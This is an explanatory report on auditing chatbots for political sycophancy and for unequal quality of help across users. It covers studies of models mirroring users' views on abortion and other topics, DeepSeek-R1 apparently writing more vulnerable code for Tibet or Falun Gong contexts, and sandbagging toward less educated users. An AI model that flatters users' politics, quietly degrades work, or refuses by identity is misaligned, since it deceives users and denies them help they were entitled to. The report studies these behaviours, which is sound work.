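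One possible reason for Claude's pattern is the content of the script, in which the strongly conservative user wants abortion to be "completely illegal, no exceptions". In an analysis outside the registered plan, Timoneda had the judges score the replies Claude gave before the test question. Its replies to that user's summary averaged 2.97, well towards the restrictive end, which Timoneda describes as accommodation. Yet all of those replies argued for exceptions, such as rape or ectopic pregnancy. Under the scoring instructions, a reply that accepts a ban with narrow exceptions scores 2 or 3 even when it is pushing back against the user. Claude may therefore have been more willing to take a position because it was objecting to a total ban, rather than flattering the user who wanted one.

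Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral are "conditional engagers", which refuse most questions but adapt to the user when they do answer. Grok averaged 4.05 with strongly liberal users and 0.07 with strongly conservative ones, so its answers tended to be somewhat restrictive even for liberals. Mistral's tended to be liberal even for conservatives, with averages of 8.35 and 6.65. DeepSeek's average fell from 8.21 to 0.09, and its slope of 1.53 misleadingly suggests a steady change. It gave liberal answers to every group except strong conservatives, where almost all of the drop occurred.

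The fifth type, "fixed position", answers most users and tells them all the same thing. No system did this on abortion.

An audit that scored only the final answer would have missed the views that some models expressed before refusing the direct question. DeepSeek and Mistral had shifted towards users in their earlier replies. When users summed up their view, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal users. Mistral's averaged 3.65 and 8.26. Even Gemma leaned towards strongly liberal users in its replies to their first three statements, before returning to the middle and refusing to answer.

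The type of difference can also change with the topic. On Catalan independence, Claude refused 96% of the time, with hardly any difference between users. DeepSeek answered about two-thirds of questions, and its position moved from 1.74 with strong unionists to 9.81 with strong supporters of independence. Grok answered strong unionists 56% of the time and strong supporters of independence 5%. A result from one controversy is therefore poor evidence of how the same model handles another.

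### How much weight the small numbers can bear

The most secure of these findings is GPT-5.5's accommodation on abortion, which rests on 649 answers. Claude's mirroring slope rests on 65, of which 48 went to one group of users. Depending on how the refused questions would have been answered, Claude's slope could be anywhere from −2.55 to 2.59, while GPT-5.5's would stay between 0.32 and 1.08. The result that matters for Claude is therefore the difference in refusals. Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral have similarly wide ranges on abortion, but all three still show accommodation under less pessimistic assumptions about the missing answers.

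The users are also artificial. Their seven messages stay the same whatever the model replies, so they never respond to its questions or objections. The two sides' scripts also differ in tone. The strongly conservative user calls abortion murder, while the strongly liberal user starts with access to healthcare. Some of the difference in how the model treats them may be a response to the intensity of the wording.

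Conversation alone can change how often a model takes a position. On Catalan independence, Claude took a position in 22 of 124 answers when the user opened with the question, but in only 10 of 713 after one of the scripted conversations. The undecided user, who sends the same number of messages without choosing a side, is therefore a useful second baseline.

All of these users revealed their politics through opinions on the topic itself, so these results may not hold for users who only name their party. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* treats stated opinions and identity labels as separate influences on a model, and Timoneda leaves labels to future work.

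### Pizza, climate change and Nazism

All six systems adjusted their answers about pineapple pizza to suit the user's taste. Each step from dislike to indifference to enthusiasm moved the first answer by an amount ranging from 1.72 points for Mistral to 4.34 for Grok. Claude averaged 4.5 with people who disliked pineapple and 8.2 with people who loved it. Timoneda concludes that restraint on politics is a choice, since the same systems can adapt to a user. The pizza result shows that they have this capacity, but it can't show that a developer deliberately switched it off for politics, because ordinary training might produce the same contrast.

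On climate change, the scale runs from outright denial at 0 to the scientific consensus at 10. GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave strong sceptics and strong believers in the science almost identical answers, with averages less than 0.2 points apart. The other two systems both treated sceptics differently, but in different ways:

- **Grok changed its position.** It averaged 9.64 with no cue and 6.78 with strong sceptics. Most of its answers to sceptics accepted that humans cause climate change but played down the danger, and about a quarter took the sceptic's side outright. Pressing for a direct answer brought Grok closer to the consensus.
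- **Gemma mostly changed whether it answered.** It took a position in a little over half of its answers to sceptics, compared with at least 96% for everyone else. When it did answer strong sceptics, it still averaged 9.47.

Gemma's results show the second scoring error in practice. Counting its refusals as 5 raises its mirroring slope on climate change from 0.20 to 0.69, mostly because of questions on which it took no position.

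The same pattern appeared in a smaller test on vaccine safety, which used a single judge. Grok averaged 6.98 with no cue, 5.21 with strong sceptics and 3.71 with moderate ones. Gemma refused strong sceptics 47% of the time.

The models showed no such differences on Nazism. They condemned it essentially as strongly for a user who said that history judged the Nazis "way too harshly" as for a neutral user, and every system averaged above 9.6 out of 10 for both. Timoneda kept the sympathetic script mild, so this does not test how the models would respond to a committed Nazi.

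### Carry-over to guns and changes between releases

The gun question tests whether a model applies what it has learned about a user to an issue the user has not mentioned. Only Grok did so in the expected direction. When it took a position, it answered a bare "Yes" to free access to guns in 16 of 46 answers to users who strongly opposed abortion, and never to users who supported abortion rights. The numbers are small, and the size of the effect depends on how the judges scored one-word answers. The test also made Grok more likely to do this, because the user had just asked it to place them on a scale from conservative to liberal.

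Timoneda had also run the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, five months before testing Grok 4.3. The table shows how often each release took a position, with the average position in brackets. A single judge scored both sets of answers.

| User | Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% (9.2) | 29% (4.4) |
| Moderately liberal | 29% (5.1) | 15% (5.1) |
| Undecided | 0% | 7% (3.3) |
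| Moderately conservative | 13% (1.9) | 33% (3.6) |
| Strongly conservative | 1% (0.0) | 16% (0.8) |

Grok 3's answers leaned toward the user's politics, whether liberal or conservative, but it hardly ever answered strong conservatives. Grok 4.3 answered conservatives more often and stopped giving strong liberals strongly liberal answers. The gap between the answers given to strong liberals and moderate conservatives shrank from 7.3 points to 0.8, because both groups now got answers slightly on the restrictive side. With refusals counted as 5, the overall averages were 5.10 for Grok 3 and 4.72 for Grok 4.3, which suggests little change.

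The comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved the earlier conversations. Nobody can now query Grok 3 to fill gaps such as the missing no-cue baseline.

### Whether facts and framing diverge too

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) used a DeepSeek model to simulate users who, unlike scripted ones, could argue back. The simulated users had five political outlooks, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, and three tones of voice. They debated immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok without naming their ideology. Each one tried to persuade the chatbot and ended the conversation with a codeword when it judged that it had succeeded or never would.

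*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots converged towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. A separate check found that the simulated users rarely abandoned their own positions, so the convergence was not mainly due to users giving way. The figure is still weak evidence that the chatbots gave different users contradictory answers. The populist-right user said people have a right to question official medical claims, while the mainstream liberal wanted medical professionals and regulators to determine vaccine safety. A chatbot could agree with both and remain consistent. The users also made different arguments, so the chatbots were not responding to the same request in each conversation.

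The stronger evidence comes from questions that Bisbee and colleagues asked the chatbots in identical words after each debate. One was whether many illegal immigrants voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT flatly said no to about 60–70% of the most conservative users, compared with more than 85% of centrists and liberals. Grok flatly said no to about 75% of liberals and 65% of the most conservative users. The remaining answers typically mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before explaining that investigations had found no evidence. The chatbots mostly varied how firmly they rejected the claim, while the substance of their answer stayed the same.

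Bisbee and colleagues found that the user's politics barely changed the chatbots' written answers on the main cause of global warming or on whether vaccines do more harm than good. The chatbots' numerical confidence ratings varied more, but Grok's average confidence that vaccines do not cause autism stayed above 95 out of 100 for every type of user. Grok shifted much more in Timoneda's vaccine test. The two studies used different wording, and Timoneda's strong sceptics said outright that vaccines do more harm than good, while Bisbee and colleagues' most conservative users mainly attacked drug companies and censorship.

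The chatbots' recommendations varied with the user's politics far more than the facts they gave did. Grok made 95% of its suggestions of right-leaning news outlets to the two conservative types of user, and 81% of its suggestions of left-leaning outlets to the two liberal types, as classified by the ratings company AllSides. Book recommendations followed a similar pattern, with 66% of ChatGPT's recommendations of George Orwell going to the populist-right user. No user had asked for reading that matched their politics.

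Bisbee and colleagues regard the effect they measured with simulated users as an upper bound, because real people express their politics less clearly and consistently. They therefore also examined 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. Using 60 pairs of terms such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", they scored the user's and ChatGPT's vocabulary from −1 (all liberal terms) to +1 (all conservative terms). When the user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 points higher on average. The difference was slightly larger, at 0.42, between conversations by the same user.

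The researchers excluded conversations in which the user had asked for a particular political viewpoint, but they could not randomly assign users' vocabulary. ChatGPT may also repeat a user's terms for clarity. If someone asks how the "death tax" works, an answer that uses that phrase could still be accurate and balanced.

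## Differences in the quality of help

Insecure code is often harder for a user to notice than a partisan answer about abortion, because the program runs and looks finished. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, gives an example. CrowdStrike had the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 build a web app about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. The app had a sign-up form, a welcome page and an admin panel for managing accounts. But the model never wrote the code that checks whether a visitor has logged in, so anyone could open the admin panel and see users' data.

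To compare the quality of work across identity cues, an auditor needs tasks with checkable results. Exam questions have known answers. Code can pass or fail tests, and reviewers can look for security flaws in it. For document review, an auditor can plant ten errors in a contract and count how many the model finds. Essays and advice are harder to use, because graders disagree about what makes them good and may prefer work that suits their own politics.

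### Code for groups that China's government disfavours

CrowdStrike's main experiment, published in November 2025, used 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as database access and cryptography. The system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and could then add a context such as "for a financial institution", "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement that China has banned. CrowdStrike tested 121 contexts and sent each combination of task and context five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. It ran R1's published weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not affect the results. A model judge rated the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). In a check against human ratings of 85 responses, the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

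R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time with no trigger words, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this relative increase of about 43% as "almost 50%". The 19% baseline is close to the 16% that *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) gives for a Western model.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. Before refusing, R1 wrote a detailed plan for the program in its visible reasoning, often with snippets of code. CrowdStrike concludes that this behaviour comes from the model's weights, because no outside filter was running.

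These triggers concern the people the code is for, not the user's opinions, so the experiment can't show how R1 treats someone who supports Tibetan independence.

The main comparison also changes two things, because "an industrial control system based in Tibet" adds both a type of system and a place. Isolating the effect of Tibet would require the rate for the same system in another place, or with no place given. CrowdStrike lists 25 contexts and nine political settings, counting "none" in each list. It tested 121 of the 225 possible combinations and gives the rate of vulnerable code for only one of those with a trigger. Uren suspects that it picked an especially striking result. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant increases for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, but whether the 8.2-point difference is more than chance depends partly on how one allows for so many comparisons.

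Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". CrowdStrike conjectures that training R1 to follow these rules may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative traits, and that this may have affected its code. Researchers call this kind of spillover from narrow training "emergent misalignment". CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code, but acknowledges that it lacks the information to establish the cause. Independent replication is more important because CrowdStrike sells security products and benefits when companies worry about insecure code.

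### A failed replication and a related study

A researcher posting online as gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, worked with Aditya Singh to compare two of CrowdStrike's triggers with a control. They tried four approaches:

- They ran 20 tasks five times under each condition and had a model judge rate the code from 1 to 5.
- They repeated this with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws.
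- They gave R1 ordinary programming problems to see whether its general ability fell.
- They ran 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a security test that Meta and CrowdStrike developed. It uses static analysis, meaning software that scans code for known dangerous patterns without running it.

None of these showed a noticeable difference. In the programming problems, R1 also worked normally for a fictional Falun Gong company, and refused only when the prompt linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

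This weakens CrowdStrike's finding but does not refute it. gersonkroiz notes that CrowdStrike left out many experimental details and that the replicators had no security background. The replicators' first judge rated 85% of the control programs as vulnerable, compared with CrowdStrike's 19%, so the tasks or the grading must have been very different. At that baseline, a trigger could add at most 15 percentage points. A test with 100 programs per condition would also often miss a gap of 8 percentage points.

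In *SecDrift* (July 2026), Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran tested whether the sector that code is for affects its security. They sent 5,355 requests to seven models, one of which returned nothing. The sector prompts covered eight kinds of American critical infrastructure, including energy, defence and nuclear power. Static analysis flagged 14.0% of programs from neutral prompts and 11.4% from sector prompts. The difference was not statistically significant, either overall or for any single sector. Placebo prompts about e-commerce and online education gave a similar rate of 10.5%.

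SecDrift used no political cues, so it does not replicate CrowdStrike's study. Its results make it less likely that the words "industrial control system" alone explain R1's extra flaws, since prompts about energy and nuclear power produced no more flagged code than neutral ones. But for any one sector, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 9 points or more, and the gap CrowdStrike reported was slightly smaller. R1 also wrote only 327 of the programs.

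The study also shows that changing the context can easily change the task. The sector prompts altered the input the program had to take in six of the nine tasks, and what it had to do in three. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran therefore added versions that changed only the terminology, such as "patient DB" for "database", and these produced flagged code 13.2% of the time. They also read 90 programs from categories where the scanners had flagged nothing and found that 24 were vulnerable, so an audit that relies on scanners alone could miss a difference in quality.

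R1 appeared to be the safest model in SecDrift, with only 1.8% of its programs flagged, but it returned code for just 43% of requests. Google's Gemma 3 27B always returned code, and the scanners flagged 16.1% of it. For a user, what matters is the chance of getting good work at all. If r(u) is the share of requests from user u that bring no usable answer, and q(u) is the share of answers that are good, that chance is

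G(u) = (1 − r(u)) × q(u).

If unflagged code counts as good, G is about 42% for R1 and 84% for Gemma. In CrowdStrike's study, R1's refusals could matter more than its extra flaws. If R1 refused 45% of Falun Gong requests and otherwise wrote code as secure as usual, G would be 0.55 × 0.81, or about 45%, compared with 81% for someone whose requests it never refused. Users can see a refusal, though, and go elsewhere.

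R1 came out in January 2025. Neither follow-up tested political triggers on DeepSeek's later models, and Timoneda's tests of DeepSeek V4 Flash measured opinions and refusals, not code.

### Accuracy for less educated and foreign users

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) provides some evidence that a user's identity can affect a model's accuracy. The researchers placed short autobiographies before 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. In one experiment, each pair of autobiographies had the same hobbies and very similar wording but different levels of education. The table shows the percentage of science questions that each model answered correctly.

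| Model | No biography | American, highly educated | American, less educated | Iranian, highly educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian but hardly changed for the highly educated one. Refusals were part of the problem. Across the study, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It refused to tell a less educated Russian which type of bomb releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat, though it correctly answered "nuclear" when no biography was given.

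Llama's results are harder to interpret. It did badly with the less educated Iranian, but almost as badly with the highly educated American, so adding any biography may have caused much of the drop.

Role-play may also explain some of Claude's errors. One biography began in broken English and introduced a man from a "small village in Russia". Claude sometimes replied in broken English as if it were the villager. When asked about investing, it said that people in "my village" did not worry about such things. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results.

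In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported "sandbagging", in which models give less accurate answers to users who seem uneducated. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) failed to reproduce this finding in six models tested on 750 hand-checked reasoning tasks. Average accuracy fell by about 1% whether the user was "very educated" or "very uneducated", and was 0.1% higher for the uneducated user. None of these differences was statistically significant.

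Differences in method could explain why the two studies reached different results. Both included Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, but Vaugrante and colleagues compared levels of education, while the other study found Claude's largest drops in accuracy when low education was combined with foreign origin. Vaugrante and colleagues also used different questions, and their averages across six models could hide a problem in one. The evidence supports only the limited conclusion that some descriptions of the user make some models less accurate.

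Irrelevant descriptions of the user can have the same effect. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) added randomly chosen descriptions, such as "an aspiring shipbroker", to factual questions. Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on trivia fell from 87.6% to 60.0%. The more advanced Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at about 92% on trivia but lost 9 points on biomedical questions. Models often claimed not to know answers they had given correctly without the description. Because the user was described as a safecracker, one model refused to say which country's parliament is called the Vouli.

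*The Personalization Trap* (2025) found that adding user profiles to memory significantly changed performance on emotional-reasoning tasks in 11 of 15 models, mostly for the worse. A test of party labels therefore needs a non-political control cue.

### Evidence about party politics

No published study appears to have tested whether models do the same objective tasks equally well for users who say they are Democrats and users who say they are Republicans. The closest studies each differ from that test in an important way.

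*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) used objective tasks and political labels, but applied the labels to the model. ChatGPT-3.5 was told to answer 24 sets of questions as various characters, including a lifelong Democrat, a lifelong Republican, a Barack Obama supporter and a Donald Trump supporter. On ethics questions, its accuracy was 27% lower in relative terms as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter. On a programming test, the difference was 49% on average and 72% with one wording of the instruction. As a Trump supporter, the model declined to answer a chemistry question, saying that its own focus was the president's policies rather than science.

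One of the instructions told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which comes close to asking for stereotypes. The results are good evidence that the model associated Trump supporters with poor reasoning, but they can't show that it would write worse code for a user who was one. The models also date from 2023, and even among them the newer GPT-4 Turbo was less affected by personas overall, although it still did 15% worse on some tests when playing a Trump supporter.

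In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) ran 3,000 trials in which six models answered questions about the 2026 American midterm elections from fixed search results, and varied what the models' stored memory contained about the user. Memories that the user was a Republican or distrusted mainstream media each shifted the models' citations towards right-leaning sources. The distrust memory also increased citations of sources containing misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 percentage points. This comes close to a quality gap, since good research requires reliable sources. However, distrust of the media is not a party affiliation, and Hagar did not measure whether the models' answers were correct.

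The politics of a text may also affect how well a model handles it. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) measured how well ten models could predict the wording of party manifestos and parliamentary speeches. It ranked five party families from 0 to 4, with equal treatment giving each a 2. Nationalist parties scored 0.4 to 0.8, social democrats 3.0 to 3.3 and conservatives 2.4 to 3.1, so this was not a simple preference for the left. In European Parliament speeches, parties whose words were harder to predict also tended to get worse translations.

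These comparisons suggest that a nationalist politician could get a worse translation even from a model whose output does not depend on who is asking. They were not paired, however, because the parties' texts differed in content as well as politics.

### How to test party and quality directly

The missing experiment would give a model the same non-political tasks from users of different parties and grade the results objectively. It could work as follows:

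1. **Choose the tasks.** Suitable ones include programming problems with hidden tests, science questions and contracts with planted errors. The model should succeed on roughly half of them with no cue, because tasks that it almost always passes or fails leave little room for a gap. Auditors will need harder tasks as models improve.
2. **Add an irrelevant cue.** The user opens with "I'm a Republican", "I'm a Democrat" or, as the non-political control, "I'm a gardener", or gives no cue.
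3. **Vary the beneficiary separately.** The same payroll program could be for a Republican Party office, a Democratic Party office or a gardening club. Combining three kinds of user with three kinds of client gives nine versions of each task, which separate the effect of the user's politics from that of the client's.
4. **Hide the cue from graders.** Automated tests do not need this, but human reviewers and model judges do. Someone should first remove comments or names in the code that reveal the party.
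5. **Record refusals, unfinished work and errors separately.** The auditor can then calculate G, the chance of getting good work, for each kind of user.

For each task t, the party gap is

Δₜ = Gₜ(Republican) − Gₜ(Democrat),

and the auditor averages it over all tasks. Suppose the model succeeds 60% of the time with no cue, 56% for gardeners, 56% for Democrats and 50% for Republicans. Comparing Republicans with the no-cue baseline would suggest a 10-point penalty. The gardener result indicates that 4 of those points come from adding an irrelevant remark, which leaves 6 that the Republican label accounts for.

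The test should also include less explicit cues, because the choice of cue can reverse a result. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that, in two small open models, stating a Black identity increased refusals, while writing the instruction in African American dialect reduced them almost to zero.

Auditors could use the same design to test coding assistants that remember their users. Hagar has released software called TRACE that lets a researcher change one stored memory while keeping the model, tools and instructions fixed. It also records everything sent to the model, so the auditor can check that nothing else differed between the Republican's request and the Democrat's.

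## Scoring answers and separating real differences from chance

At the end of Timoneda's conversations about Nazism, the user insisted on a straight answer to "was it evil or not?", and most systems replied "Yes". The two model judges were given that word without the question. Often one judge scored it 5, for deliberate neutrality, and the other 0, for defending Nazism. Gemma's average for that final answer fell to 5.3 out of 10, with an apparent gap of almost a point between Nazi sympathisers and neutral users. When Timoneda rescored the one-word answers in context, Gemma's average rose to 10 and the gap disappeared.

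Hidden tests can score code mostly without a reader's judgement, but a person or model has to read an answer about abortion to decide what position it takes. Human readers are the usual standard, though they are slow and have their own political views. Timoneda's study produced almost 28,000 answers to classify. Most audits of this size therefore use model judges and have people check a sample.

### What the judge should see

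Timoneda's judges saw only the answer, which usefully hid the user's politics from them. Human coders use party labels as a shortcut when they classify political statements. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) repeats an experiment on such coders with language models and argues that party names will guide models in the same way. Other irrelevant labels do affect model judges. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o favoured whichever of two texts was labelled "new". On one dataset, swapping the labels produced a verdict shift of 16% for GPT-4o and 4% for Gemini. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) extends such tests to labels for gender, race and status.

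The judge still needs to see the question. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* used a good compromise, giving its judges the policy dilemma, the news item and the model's comment, but not the opinion the user had expressed.

Answers can also reveal the user's politics, for example by beginning "As a fellow conservative". An auditor can mask such phrases and check whether the scores change. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) ran this check with country names in *Poli-Bias*. They gave seven models pairs of hypothetical conflicts in which two countries swapped the roles of aggressor and target, and had Claude Opus 4.5 score from 0 to 15 how unequally each pair of answers treated the countries. Masking the names barely changed the scores. Agreement between the masked and unmasked scores was 0.97, compared with 0.99 when Claude scored the same unmasked answers again.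 Party politics is harder to mask, because an argument against abortion sounds conservative even without a label.

### How closely model judges agree with people

Studies report their checks in different ways:

| Study | Comparison | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timoneda | Two judges, type of answer | 27,828 answers | 93.9% agreement, kappa 0.885 |
| Timoneda | Two judges, position | 16,076 answers | Correlation 0.92 |
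| Timoneda | Judges' average and one human coder, position | 145 answers | Correlation 0.74 |
| CrowdStrike | Judge and one human, whether code is vulnerable | 85 programs | 91% accuracy |
| Abboud and colleagues | Claude and two humans, unequal treatment | 50 pairs of answers | Kappa 0.50 (0.75 between the humans) |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If p is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance,

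κ = (p − c)/(1 − c).

Correcting for chance agreement matters when nearly all answers are of one type. On Nazism, Timoneda's judges agreed 98% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.25, because almost every answer took a position and even careless judges would usually have agreed.

The 0.74 correlation with a human coder and the 93.9% agreement measure different things. For the human check, Timoneda scored 700 answers about abortion from an earlier GPT model by hand. The judges classified 527 as refusals and disagreed about another 28, which left 145 for comparing positions. On those, the judges' average was within one point of the human score 78% of the time. The model never argued for restricting abortion, so the human scores covered only the upper half of the scale. A narrow range tends to lower a correlation, so 0.74 may understate how well the judges score answers. But the check can't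 show how well they score conservative answers, which auditors of political differences also need to know.

The human coder also saw a slight liberal lean, a score of 6 or 7, in 208 of the 555 answers that were set aside as refusals or disputed. Some of the answers the judges called refusals would have looked to a reader like mild opinions.

CrowdStrike's 91% figure for its judge's accuracy is also imprecise. It comes from 85 programs, so the true accuracy could plausibly be between about 83% and 95%. The bigger problem is that the check could not show whether the judge made more mistakes when the code was for Tibetans or Falun Gong, because it included fewer than one program, on average, for each of the 121 contexts CrowdStrike tested.

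### Why overall accuracy can mislead

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) uses a long-known problem in epidemiology to explain why that omission matters. A judge that makes different errors in two groups can create a false difference between them or hide a real one, whatever its overall accuracy.

Suppose 20% of programs are vulnerable whether or not the prompt mentions Falun Gong, and the judge catches 90% of the vulnerable ones in both cases. It wrongly flags 5% of secure programs when the prompt doesn't mention Falun Gong and 15% when it does. The judge would then flag 22% of all programs in the first group and 30% in the second. If the groups are the same size, its overall accuracy is 90%, yet the whole 8-point gap comes from its errors.

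An auditor who knows the error rates can undo this. If h is the share of vulnerable programs the judge catches and f the share of secure programs it wrongly flags, then

true rate = (reported rate − f)/(h − f).

This gives 20% for both groups. The auditor has to estimate h and f separately for each identity cue, using a human-scored sample. These estimates are also uncertain, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives methods for correcting judge errors and reporting the remaining uncertainty.

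Another method, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average score over all the answers and adds the average of human score minus judge score on the answers that both scored. In simulations with 500 items, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that the method's 95% intervals contained the true value 94–95% of the time. The method works even with a poor judge, but the intervals are wider, so the auditor needs more human scores to narrow them.

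### Judges with politics of their own

*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested three model judges on a left-leaning answer, a right-leaning answer and a balanced one. On a scale where positive numbers mean left, their average scores were +50.1, −62.3 and +15.5. The judges agreed closely with each other in the study, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91, but on average they scored the balanced answer as left-leaning, so high agreement between judges does not rule out a shared bias.

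A judge's constant bias does little harm to a paired comparison because, as Kaplan (2026) argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, biases that affect both sides equally cancel. If a judge scores every answer 15 points too far left, the difference between Republicans and Democrats stays the same. An uneven scale is more harmful. In *PoliticsBench*, the right-leaning answer was 78 points from the balanced one and the left-leaning answer only 35. If the two answers were equally partisan, a judge like this would make a shift to the right look more than twice as large as an equal shift to the left. But the right-leaning answer may have been more extreme, and one answer of each kind is too few to tell.

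Smaller models can be much worse judges. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three open models with about 7 billion parameters classify 280 tweets by their stance on abortion. Human annotators labelled 67.5% of the tweets as against abortion, but the models labelled only 28–44% that way and called too many neutral. A judge that made this mistake in an audit could miss a chatbot's shift towards conservative users. Kotte also shows that matching the human total doesn't prove a judge is accurate. One model estimated that 43.0% of another set of tweets were hate speech, exactly the human figure, but only because its errors cancelled out when it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others.

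Using judges from several developers helps reveal such problems. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used Claude, Grok and DeepSeek partly because their political tendencies differ. Abboud and colleagues rescored every pair with GLM-4.7, a model from a different developer. Its scores were 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude's on the politically sensitive pairs, but they supported the same conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. Timoneda's judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were also among the systems tested, and the main scoring rule excluded an answer from the analysis of positions if they disagreed about its type. Timoneda therefore repeated the analysis with each judge alone, and the main results held, apart from a few small effects such as Grok's carry-over to guns.

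Because most models lean left, models on a scoring panel may share a blind spot. Human coders from different political parties would provide a better check if they scored the same sample of answers without seeing the user's identity.

### Measuring the shift towards each side

Once the answers have scores, the auditor can measure how far each side's answers moved from the no-cue baseline. Let higher scores mean more liberal positions, and let m₀, m_D and m_R be the average scores with no cue, for Democrats and for Republicans. Then

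shift towards Democrats = m_D − m₀,

shift towards Republicans = m₀ − m_R,

gap = m_D − m_R,

asymmetry = (m₀ − m_R) − (m_D − m₀) = 2m₀ − m_D − m_R.

A positive asymmetry means that the model moves further for Republicans. A ratio of the two shifts would be less stable.

The baseline cancels out of the gap between answers to opposing cues, but it counts twice in the asymmetry, which compares how far each cue shifts answers from the baseline. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that even the no-cue baseline may reflect an assumption about who is asking. In Timoneda's study, GPT-5.5's answers on Catalan independence averaged 2.80 for strong unionists and 6.95 for strong supporters of independence, so the asymmetry could change substantially with the choice of baseline.

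| Baseline | Shift towards unionists | Shift towards independence supporters | Gap | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue (6.09) | 3.29 | 0.86 | 4.15 | 2.43 |
| Undecided user (5.65) | 2.85 | 1.30 | 4.15 | 1.55 |

GPT-5.5's answers moved further for unionists with either baseline, but the asymmetry is over a third smaller when the baseline is an undecided user instead of a user who gives no political cue. The two baselines are not perfectly comparable, because the no-cue figure covers only the first answer in each conversation.

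Asymmetry is also harder to measure precisely. An auditor needs three times as many answers per group to estimate the asymmetry as precisely as the gap, if the three groups are the same size and their answers are equally variable.

### Allowing for repeat-answer variation

Because a model's answers vary by chance, an audit that counts how often answers to Republicans and Democrats differ will find differences even when the model ignores politics. The auditor therefore has to subtract the rate at which answers differ under the same cue. If d is the rate of disagreement between two sets of answers, and R′ and D′ are second runs with the same cues,

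excess difference = d(R, D) − ½[d(R, R′) + d(D, D′)].

If a model's answers to Republicans and to Democrats differ in 30% of pairs, and its repeated answers to the same kind of user differ in 22%, the excess is 8 percentage points.

For a similar comparison, Abboud and colleagues reworded the first sentence of a prompt without changing the countries. Swapping countries that were in conflict or political tension increased the score for unequal treatment by 1.24 points more than rewording did. Swapping fictional or uncontested countries also added 0.57 points, so only the remaining 0.67 points can reasonably be attributed to the politics of the conflict.

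Average shifts in position do not need this subtraction, since chance moves answers left as often as right, but the variation still makes the average less certain. An auditor can check the whole procedure with what Kaplan calls a null test, comparing two runs of the same model under the same cue, which should show no difference beyond chance. In Kaplan's experiments on two small open models, most of the noise came from the tested model, not the judge, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

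Some researchers try to avoid the noise by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero. Abboud and colleagues did so for most of their tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this unless researchers want to study the model at that setting. Suppose a chatbot normally refuses 55% of conservatives and 45% of liberals. If its first word decides whether it refuses, then at zero temperature it could refuse every conservative and no liberal, turning a 10-point gap into a 100-point one.

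Asking each question several times makes the average score more precise, but only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, asking twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. The remaining third comes from which questions the auditor happened to choose.

### What refusals hide

Leaving out refusals can create a false gap in positions. Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives ask a chatbot whether abortion should be legal. If it never refused, its answers to each group would score 8 in half the conversations and 4 in the other half. It answers every liberal, for an average of 6, but refuses conservatives in 40 of the 50 conversations where it would have scored 8. The remaining 60 answers average 4.67, so the auditor finds a gap of 1.33 points although the underlying positions are the same.

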